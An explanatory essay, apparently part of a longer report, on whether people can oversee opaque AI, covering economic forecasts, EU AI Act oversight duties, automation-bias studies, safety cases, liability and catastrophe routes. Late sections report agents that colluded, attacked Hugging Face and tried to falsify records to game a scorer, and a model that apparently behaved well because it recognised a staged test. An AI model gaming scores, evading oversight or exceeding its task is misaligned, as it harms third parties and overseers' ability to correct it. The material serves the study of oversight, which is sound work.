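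Those figures are the medians of the economists' individual low and high estimates, so they show how unsure a typical economist was rather than how much economists disagreed with one another. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' distributions into one, about a seventh of the probability fell below 45%.

The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth may seem low for a world in which machines outperform people at most tasks. People in the AI industry and AI policy expected more, with a median of 5.3% and a range of 2.3% to 9.3%. Economists most often justified their caution by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population.

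### What the questionnaire leaves out

None of the forecasting questions is about whether people will be able to understand AI systems. In the closest one, forecasters estimate the probability that an expert panel will agree in 2030 that the most advanced systems generally do what people ask, avoid obvious harms and need minimal oversight for most tasks. A system could meet this description without anyone knowing how it works.

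In the scenarios, an ability also counts as achieved only if AI is as reliable as a professional and its computing cost is no higher than a professional's pay for the same time. The price condition leaves out the cost of checking. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 for an opinion and AI can produce one for $20 of computing, but another lawyer has to spend $600 worth of time checking it. The AI opinion meets the price condition, but a client who wanted it checked would save money by hiring the first lawyer instead.

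Respondents were free to allow for the difficulty of checking AI's work. Karger and colleagues told them that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration might delay its use. But they did not list the difficulty of checking, so there is no way to know how many respondents considered it. It is also unclear how an expert panel would establish that AI was as reliable as professionals at work that nobody could check.

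### What forecasters wrote about people in the loop

Some respondents' written explanations of their forecasts discuss whether people will still supervise AI. One superforecaster thought that under moderate progress, some jobs would survive until 2050 because AI couldn't do them or still needed a human in the loop to review or approve its work. Under rapid progress, the same forecaster expected that "the human often is worse being in the loop than not", and thought participation might stop falling at around 25%. If that is right, a rule requiring human approval would make results worse as well as more expensive. The forecaster doesn't say why human involvement would make results worse, and the reason could just as easily be slowness or carelessness as a failure to understand.

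An economist who expected 4% growth up to 2030 worried that if AI progressed rapidly, its capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control and govern it. In the economist's worst case, people would lose control of AI systems or of global stability, and growth would fall to zero.

Others expected people to keep some jobs because other people would want them there, which is close to Garicano's case of work that still needs a human act. One economist thought that under rapid progress only a few people would still have traditional jobs by 2050, mostly where society prefers a human, such as in politics and parts of teaching and medicine. A superforecaster listed judges and politicians, with politicians perhaps staying to keep AI aligned with human aims, and wondered whether there would be new jobs for "alignment professionals".

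These passages show that some forecasters thought about supervision, but not how many did. Karger and colleagues published 36 rationales on four outcomes. For each outcome, they divided forecasters into high, middle and low groups by their unconditional forecasts for 2030. A language model scored the rationales for clarity, argument and evidence, and the researchers published the three highest-scoring ones from each group, excluding any that seemed mostly AI-generated.

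This selection gives unusual views extra space. On participation, the low group had 9 of the 98 forecasters but supplied 3 of the 9 published rationales, including the one about humans making things worse. Karger and colleagues also used a language model to count themes across all the rationales. To explain their participation forecasts, economists most often mentioned job losses, retraining and movement between jobs, demographic change and past participation rates. Supervision and understanding were not among the most common themes.

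### Three places to put the same doubt

A forecaster who suspects that people won't be able to understand the most advanced AI could account for this by changing the probability she gives a scenario, widening the range of outcomes within it, or using a different model of how AI affects the economy.

Probabilities matter because an overall forecast is a weighted average. If p is the probability of rapid progress, then

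expected growth = p × growth under rapid progress + (1 − p) × growth otherwise

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives a 40% chance to rapid progress with 8% growth, and a 60% chance to slower progress with 2% growth. Forecaster B gives a 10% chance to rapid progress with 6% growth, and a 90% chance to slower progress with 2.4%. Their expected growth rates are

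A: 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2% = 4.4%

B: 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2.4% = 2.76%

If A adopted B's probabilities but kept its own growth figures, its forecast would fall to 2.6%, so A and B differ mainly about how likely rapid progress is. Someone who believed that nobody could make opaque systems reliable might think rapid progress less likely, since the survey's scenarios require reliability.

A forecaster might instead accept that rapid AI progress is likely but be unsure how it would affect the economy. Suppose she thinks growth would be 6% if firms can check AI's work and 1% if they can't, and considers the two equally likely. Her average forecast is 3.5%, the same as that of someone who confidently expects 3.5%. Giving a range would show that she is less certain, but not that her uncertainty is about whether firms can check AI's work. One economist in the survey expected 3.5% growth up to 2030 but,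 for 2050, gave a low figure of −100%, because of a risk of catastrophe of at least 10%, and a best case of 20%.

The model a forecaster uses can matter even more. In a simple one, output grows in line with what AI can do. In another, a firm can use only as much AI work as its staff can check:

usable output = the smaller of (AI output, output that people can check)

If AI output and the capacity to check it both start at 100, and output triples while checking capacity rises by 20%, usable output rises only to 120. Making AI even more capable would not increase usable output. Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, in which verification limits growth, is a fuller version of this idea.

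Published economic models differ widely for other reasons. In research Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Survey respondents gave numbers and reasons but no equations, so any difference between their models would show up only as disagreement about what happens within a scenario.

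### What economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are. They treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario and rapid progress as another, and divided the variance into four parts. For economists, the shares were:

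| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

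For the invented forecasters A and B, disagreement about which scenario will happen makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about outcomes within each scenario makes up only 3%. By contrast, when real economists forecast growth in 2030, disagreement within scenarios contributed over 50 times as much variance as disagreement about which scenario would happen. Economists who agree about the chance of rapid progress can therefore expect very different results from it. Karger and colleagues say the economists differ over how quickly firms will adopt AI, whether new jobs will replace lost ones, and how governments and other institutions will respond.

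Difficulty in understanding AI could affect all of these, but respondents were not asked about it, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement it explains.

The result for 2050 is weaker evidence against Cunningham than the result for 2030. The scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030 and leave the next twenty years open. One economist expected AI to reach the same level by 2050 in all three scenarios, and another thought the state of AI in 2030 would have little effect on its state in 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress up to 2030 may therefore imagine very different AI in 2050, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about the economy. That could partly explain why disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% to 39.7% of the variance for participation.

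Combining slow and moderate progress causes a similar problem, but probably a smaller one. A quarter of economists gave slow progress a probability of 60% or more, and another quarter gave it less than 17%. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, so raising the probability of slow progress from 17% to 60% lowers the combined forecast by only about 0.3 percentage points. The disagreement within scenarios has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so most of it must have another source.

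Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have pictured the same scenario differently, but say that their rationales were fairly consistent. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 to help officials test their policies. The report describes five possible futures and deliberately gives no probabilities. Officials and outside experts started from uncertainties such as how capable AI will be, how much autonomy people will grant it and whether it will replace workers. They combined these in different ways and kept combinations that were plausible and clearly different.

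Two of the five futures assume the same level of AI, which matches most people at most mental tasks and outperforms them in some fields. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks, many new kinds of job appear and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", AI does most tasks without human involvement, many workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad.

The contrast between the two futures shows that AI's capability need not determine how much people are involved. But the futures also differ in international cooperation and in how widely access to AI is spread, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of keeping people in the loop. A person in the loop also may not understand what she approves. In its general findings, the Government Office for Science expects the performance and safety of AI systems to become harder to evaluate as the systems become more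 capable.

Leaving out probabilities makes sense for testing whether a plan would survive in different futures, but officials need at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend. Suppose a programme to train independent AI auditors costs £1 billion and would prevent £5 billion of losses, but only in Transformation Economy. The programme is worth the money if that scenario has more than a 20% chance of happening. Officials would have to get an estimate of that chance from somewhere other than the scenarios.

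### Faster progress and higher risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a regular panel of AI experts, many of them from outside economics. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities:

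| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress thus makes the estimated risk five times as high by 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as high by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because governments and society would have less time to adapt. Their reason is related to the weak claim about opacity, that people won't understand AI systems in the time available, but the experts were thinking about adaptation in general. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a catastrophe on this scale. These probabilities don't show how a failure to understand AI could lead to such a catastrophe.

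The experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An error that reviewers fail to notice could cause that much harm even if AI never becomes much more capable than it is now.

Risk forecasts include unlikely disasters that median growth forecasts leave out. A 5% chance of catastrophe barely affects the median, which depends only on the middle of the distribution. An official who read only that economists expect 3.5% growth under rapid progress would not learn about this risk.

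### Understanding AI and understanding its effects

In July 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed the statement "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to work out the economics of this change and to steer AI towards complementing people. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its title from Korinek, one of the organisers. Another organiser, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, said that AI capabilities are advancing far faster than "our understanding of the economic implications".

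The economists' complaint is about AI's effects on the economy, not the opacity of AI systems. Programmers might be able to read every line that an AI tool writes and still not know how the tool will affect their wages, and better interpretability tools would do little to help them find out. An airline can add up the fuel it saves by using a neural network's weather forecasts even if nobody knows how the network makes them, but better economic statistics wouldn't explain how the network works.

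Economists lack good measurements. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. Some record what people use chatbots for, while others estimate what AI could do in theory and usually give higher figures. The five measures differ most for jobs that people often consider at risk, such as telemarketer, tax preparer and writer. More data could reduce this kind of ignorance. For example, Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP now track employment in more than 730 occupations in near real time.

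If nobody could judge the quality of AI's work, economists would have trouble measuring its contribution, however good their surveys of jobs were. When a company buys a million dollars' worth of AI-written software with a fault that no reviewer notices, the purchase can count towards national output this year, and the damage may come years later. Growth figures could then look healthy while unnoticed faults accumulate.

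### How far to trust the forecasts

Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past figures because their survey showed charts of historical data. This effect, called anchoring, could help explain why forecasters who were told to imagine superhuman AI still expected growth that America has seen before. However, economists gave reasons for their caution, and AI experts who answered the same survey still forecast noticeably faster growth under rapid progress. Showing the charts to only half of the respondents, chosen at random, would test for anchoring directly.

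Past data may be a particularly poor guide to the effects of opacity. A firm that installed an electric motor could usually see whether it worked and call an engineer if it didn't. The slow spread of electricity is therefore weak evidence of how fast firms will adopt systems whose mistakes they can't recognise. Firms might adopt these systems more slowly because of the risk, or faster because they don't notice the mistakes.

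The sample is another weakness. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results. But weighting can't correct for any difference in opinion between people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and everyone else.

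Karger and colleagues also treated growth above 10% as 10% and participation below 45% as 45% when they combined the distributions, to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating the results. But a world where a quarter of adults work then counts the same as one where 45% do, so the analysis is least informative about the outcomes that most concern people who fear losing control of AI.

In a February 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the earlier main survey. The two groups' growth forecasts for each scenario were similar, which suggests that economists can change their minds about how likely rapid AI progress is without changing their view of how it would affect growth. The higher probability may also come from who was surveyed, since the panel recruited its economists separately.

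The Forecasting Research Institute argues that precise forecasts are useful because people can eventually compare them with what happened. This will work for the unconditional forecasts, but only one of the three scenarios can come true by 2030, so forecasts that assumed the other two will remain untested. If AI progress is rapid but growth disappoints, the result won't show whether firms failed to understand AI or just took a long time to install it. To separate these explanations in a future survey, researchers could ask forecasters how much AI output people will be able to check at a reasonable cost, and then ask for growth and employment forecasts that assume a high amount and a low amount.

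## Can law and organisations oversee systems that nobody fully understands?

The European Union's AI Act will soon require people to supervise some AI output, however much of it they are able to check. The Act places special duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them.

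### How much understanding European law requires

Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do well enough to monitor it and notice faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer
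- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools exist
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

An overseer can meet all these requirements without knowing how a neural network computes its answers. If a CV-screening system often misjudges people returning from parental leave, the overseer needs to know that and recognise such cases. This requires predicting the system's mistakes more than understanding how it works. That may still be too much to require for a general-purpose model, because even its developers don't know everything it can do.

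The right to an explanation is modest too. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, an affected person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that a model had scored her application, a loan officer had followed the score, and the main reasons were her income and short credit history. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. The applicant could challenge a wrong income figure, but she couldn't tell whether dozens of smaller facts had tipped the decision, as in Yampolskiy's mortgage example, unless the bank had tested for that.

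### A right that few people can use yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems through an amending law known as the Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the chapter that contains Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

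Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had given 2 August 2026 as its starting date, so the right already exists in law. But it may not help anyone yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

The Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed chapter applies, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86. A bank could then keep using an older system indefinitely without complying, whereas systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Courts may read the law differently, and people may have other rights in the meantime. AlgoSoc published an argument that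 Article 86 will have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar right.

### Do human overseers improve decisions?

Article 14 assumes that a suitably equipped person can catch a system's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world that rely on human oversight. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machine, some let officials depart from an algorithm's advice, and others called for "meaningful" oversight. He found that most research suggests people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight.

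For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite error with software that scores defendants' risk, often detaining people it recommended releasing. A judge may have good reasons to depart from a score, since the software leaves out things that matter to the decision. But judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend. Green also mentions a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

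He also objects that these policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm because an official will approve each decision, and then blame the official when something goes wrong, even though she had little power over how the system worked.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each one they compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They measured the difference as

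g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

On average, adding the weaker partner made results somewhat worse (−0.23), though the combinations still beat people working alone (0.64). Compared with the stronger partner alone, the combinations did worse when people had to choose between fixed options (−0.27). They did slightly better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19), but that gain could have been chance.

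The result depended most on who was better to begin with. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. If the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks and found both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

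Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. If so, human review becomes less useful as AI overtakes people at more tasks. Giving people explanations or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference on average.

These experiments mostly used older AI, and their scores don't measure everything an overseer is for. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overturns ten good decisions, at a cost of $100 each, and stops one mistaken payment of $50,000. The system ends up with nine more wrong decisions, but she has saved $49,000. Article 14 aims to prevent harm, so a reviewer could fail the accuracy test and still be worth having, though somebody would have to show that she catches the expensive mistakes.

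### Doctors with better machines

Most of the recent trials have been in medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helped doctors diagnose cases better than their usual resources did. GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference, although it did well on its own, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis, but *AI Consilium* reports that doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

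*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined when doctors change their minds. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

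In the published counts, CORA was right in 171 cases where the doctors were wrong at first and in 473 where they were right at first. CORA alone therefore answered 644 of the 736 questions correctly, or 87.5%. The doctors improved a lot with its help, but they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

### Why people accept wrong answers

If the physicians had always accepted CORA's answer, they would have caught none of its errors. They had the right answer in 48 cases where CORA was wrong, and kept it in 31 of them. The citations seem to have strongly influenced whether they kept it. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to.

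Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so wrong answers with plausible sources may simply have been harder to spot. Still, a supervisor who can't follow a system's reasoning will look for outside evidence that its answer is sound, and the study suggests that she can misread that evidence too.

Automation bias can be much stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

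People can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, yet AI assistance did not improve their average performance because they gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposed letting AI handle the cases where it is confident and showing its advice to doctors only when they are unsure. Doctors would then wrongly override the AI much less often, but nobody would review the cases where it was confident and wrong.

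Some studies in more realistic settings found less automation bias. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made an error by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. The figure is low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times, so about one in ten of its wrong answers led to such an error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which doctors who received a chatbot's assessments wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from other doctors' notes. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though the comparison could miss an occasional mistake that a doctor took from the chatbot.

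Opacity probably makes automation bias worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research showing that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to verify. Article 14's requirement to stay "aware" of the bias seems unlikely to offset this, because Green reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act puts the duty mainly on the companies that supply AI, so it doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a radiologist 30 seconds per scan may do more to cause automation bias than the software's maker.

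*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out three things that determine whether oversight works, namely whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether her interventions are effective. If each is a proportion, then

share of errors stopped = detectable × identified × successfully corrected

Suppose 80% of a system's errors leave signs that an overseer could see, she identifies half of those errors, and 90% of her corrections succeed. She would then stop 36% of all errors. Training her to identify every detectable error would raise that to 72%. Even if all her corrections also succeeded, she would stop only 80%, because the remaining errors leave no sign that she could see.

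### Relying on a record

If overseers often make results worse, an organisation might do better to trust a system with a good record. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends this approach for medicine, where doctors often know that a treatment works before anyone knows why, as they did with aspirin. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) have a more general version called computational reliabilism, which bases trust in a computer's results on a record of reliability.

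The argument is strongest when a system handles many similar cases and people soon learn whether it was right. If the true failure rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably possible:

p ≈ 3 / n

Even if nobody understands how a system works, 3,000 successes with no failures support a claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. A hospital could run such a test on a system that reads scans, and would learn more about whether to trust the system than from a plausible explanation of a single scan.

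A system's track record becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because rarer failures take more cases to rule out. To show that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a hospital would need three million successes. A track record also covers only the conditions that produced it. If the hospital buys a new scanner or the supplier updates the model, the old successes may not count. This is a bigger problem for AI than for a drug like aspirin, whose chemistry stays the same, because a company can replace a model overnight.

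A system that behaves differently when people test it poses a harder problem. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would act badly in real use. A safe model passes every test, and a bad one passes each test half the time. After five passes, the chance that the model is bad falls to

(0.1 × 0.5⁵) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵) = 0.35%

If a bad model could recognise tests and always passed them, the chance would stay at 10% no matter how many tests were run. This concern has some experimental support, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in the blackmail test seems to have depended partly on recognising that the scenario was staged.

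Records from real use could avoid this problem, because the model isn't in a test. They can justify relying on a model when people notice its mistakes soon and can tolerate them, as with a misfiled invoice. If a mistake could stay hidden, or would be unacceptable even once, an organisation needs some other reason for confidence, and it usually has to get it from people who know more about the system than its users do.

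### Auditors and evaluators on the inside

Green would move the main responsibility from the official who handles each case to the agency that chose the algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved its reasons. For example, an agency that planned to have staff use AI to detect fake reviews could run a test like the one Vaccaro and colleagues describe, and would find that the staff made the results worse. Agency leaders would need to understand the test but not the algorithm. Public approval is a weaker safeguard if the public can't judge the evidence, so somebody independent would have to examine it for them.

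Outside auditors could oversee such systems. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The EU's Omnibus lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, appoint independent auditors for some systems, including those whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, question staff and order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. These powers address secrecy well, but they do much less about the other causes of opacity.

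An auditor therefore has to understand the developer's tests, records and safety procedures well enough to judge whether they are adequate and whether staff followed them. She can do this without being able to read the model's internal computation. But a developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model if the procedures test for the wrong things. A yearly audit may also come too late, since a developer can release several models between audits.

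Embedded evaluators would see more because they work inside the developer, though an outside organisation employs them, and have continuing access to unreleased models and the staff who train them. They can watch a problem develop and ask for another test before a release. To be useful, they need to understand the evidence well enough to disagree with the developer's experts, which few people can do. They also need the freedom to report what they find. Someone who depends on the company for access, or hopes to work there, has a reason to keep quiet, so the terms of an evaluator's contract may matter as much as their expertise.

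### Writing down why a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Engineers have long used safety cases for systems such as nuclear plants and railways, and OpenAI described them for AI in September 2026. The developer has to write down its claims and the reasons for them, so that a reviewer can challenge each step.

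A safety case for an AI agent that pays a company's bills could rest on any of three claims. The first is that the agent can't do serious harm because it isn't capable enough to get around the company's controls. This depends on tests of what the agent can do. The second is that the controls would stop even a capable and hostile agent, because separate software blocks any payment above $1,000 and a person must approve every new recipient. To assess this claim, a reviewer mostly has to understand the controls, which people designed and can inspect. The third is that the agent would never try to cause harm. Opacity weakens this claim the most, because it requires evidence about the agent's aims.

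The argument that an agent is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm gets weaker with each more capable model. The argument that controls will stop it holds for longer, but a good enough agent might find a flaw in the payment software or persuade the person to approve a bad recipient. Developers would then have to rely more on evidence about what the agent is trying to do. Chains of thought could provide some of that evidence for as long as they remain readable.

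Reviewers also need to look for what the argument leaves out. Suppose the case for the payment agent lists ten ways it could cause harm and shows that each has a probability below 0.1%. The chance of harm from those ten causes is at most 1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the list omits a serious one, that is the larger risk, and more work on the ten listed causes won't reduce it. The people who wrote the case are badly placed to estimate that 5%, which is a good reason to have an outsider look for flaws in the case.

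### Who pays when nobody can explain the failure

Liability rules require the least understanding of a system in advance, because a court examines the system after it has done harm. If an injured patient has to prove that a hospital or a developer was careless, opacity makes her case harder, since she may be unable to show what went wrong inside the model. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm its system causes whether or not it was careless, so she would not have to prove carelessness. Under either rule, she would still have to show that the system caused her injury.

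Strict liability gives the company a reason to find out how its system fails, and the company is usually better able to do so than the patient. But that incentive is limited by how much the company can pay. A firm with $10 million in assets loses no more from causing $1 billion of damage than from causing $10 million, so it has little financial reason to prevent the larger loss.

Compulsory insurance could help by making firms pay for the risk before the harm occurs. An insurer can set a premium without knowing how a model works, but it needs to know how often the model fails, how much each failure costs and whether failures happen together. Whether they happen together is especially hard to judge for AI, because many firms use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million,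 give or take about $10 million. If all the firms use one model and the failures come from a single hidden fault, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

Years of claims might not reveal the difference. In the second case, the chance of ten years without a loss is 0.99^10, or about 90%, and an insurer that took such a record as proof of safety might cut its prices. The insurer would need people who understood how the firms' systems were connected, even if nobody understood the model. Without them, it would have to limit its cover for this kind of loss, and the firms or their victims would bear any losses it didn't cover.

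## How could a loss of understanding lead to a catastrophe?

Some AI researchers fear a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of AI systems. Opacity can't cause this by itself. For example, nobody can explain most of the moves in a chess endgame table, but the table is harmless. For a catastrophe to happen, something else would have to go wrong too. A system with harmful aims might get past its overseers, AI systems might take over AI research and do it faster than people can review it, or institutions might hand over so many decisions to AI that people can't take them back.

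Each of these routes has several steps. If p₁ is the chance of the first step, and each later p is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole route is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a catastrophe requires four steps and each has a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. If people cut the chance of any one step to 10%, the total falls to about 1%, so they don't need to block every step. But a single cause, such as a race between companies, could make several steps more likely at once. Nobody has good estimates for the separate steps, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only an overall chance of catastrophe.

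### Approving a system with the wrong aims

Misalignment means that a system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. For it to lead to a catastrophe without anyone noticing in time:

1. Training has to give a model a harmful aim, such as getting a high score by any means.
2. Reviewers have to approve the model's work because it looks good, so that further training rewards the same behaviour.
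3. People have to give the model access to something dangerous, or fail to keep it out.
4. The model has to do enormous damage before anyone can stop it.

Wen and colleagues' experiments support the first two steps, since ordinary training taught their models to give wrong answers that people accepted. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far agents may go for a good score. Three researchers investigated it, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

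OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test scored by a program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. Many had been mistakenly given impossible tasks. They worked together to find a way to fool the scoring program, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

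The agents believed that the scorer would check the records of their actions for cheating, so many looked for ways to falsify those records. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed with answers they had already obtained by cheating. Because this was a test, the scores didn't necessarily affect any model, but training a model with the same scoring program would reward it for cheating.

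The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a score in ways nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that they want power over people. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, when the agents reasoned about falsifying records, it was always to fool the automated scorer rather than a person.

Developers could have intervened early by removing impossible tasks or having experts examine a sample of high-scoring work. They could also have monitored the agents' messages and chains of thought, since the agents discussed cheating for about two days before the attack. The next safeguard is to limit what agents can access, which can work even if nobody knows what a model is trying to do. Waiting to intervene until the damage has begun is the riskiest option because agents work quickly.

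Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate as a method of oversight, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). This is an experienced researcher's judgement, but no incident so far has come close to that outcome.

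### Reading the messages afterwards

People can learn from a near miss only if they can work out what happened. The agents in the July incident exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. If each averaged 100 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 470 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of full-time work, to read them all once. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, over three visits.

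They also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

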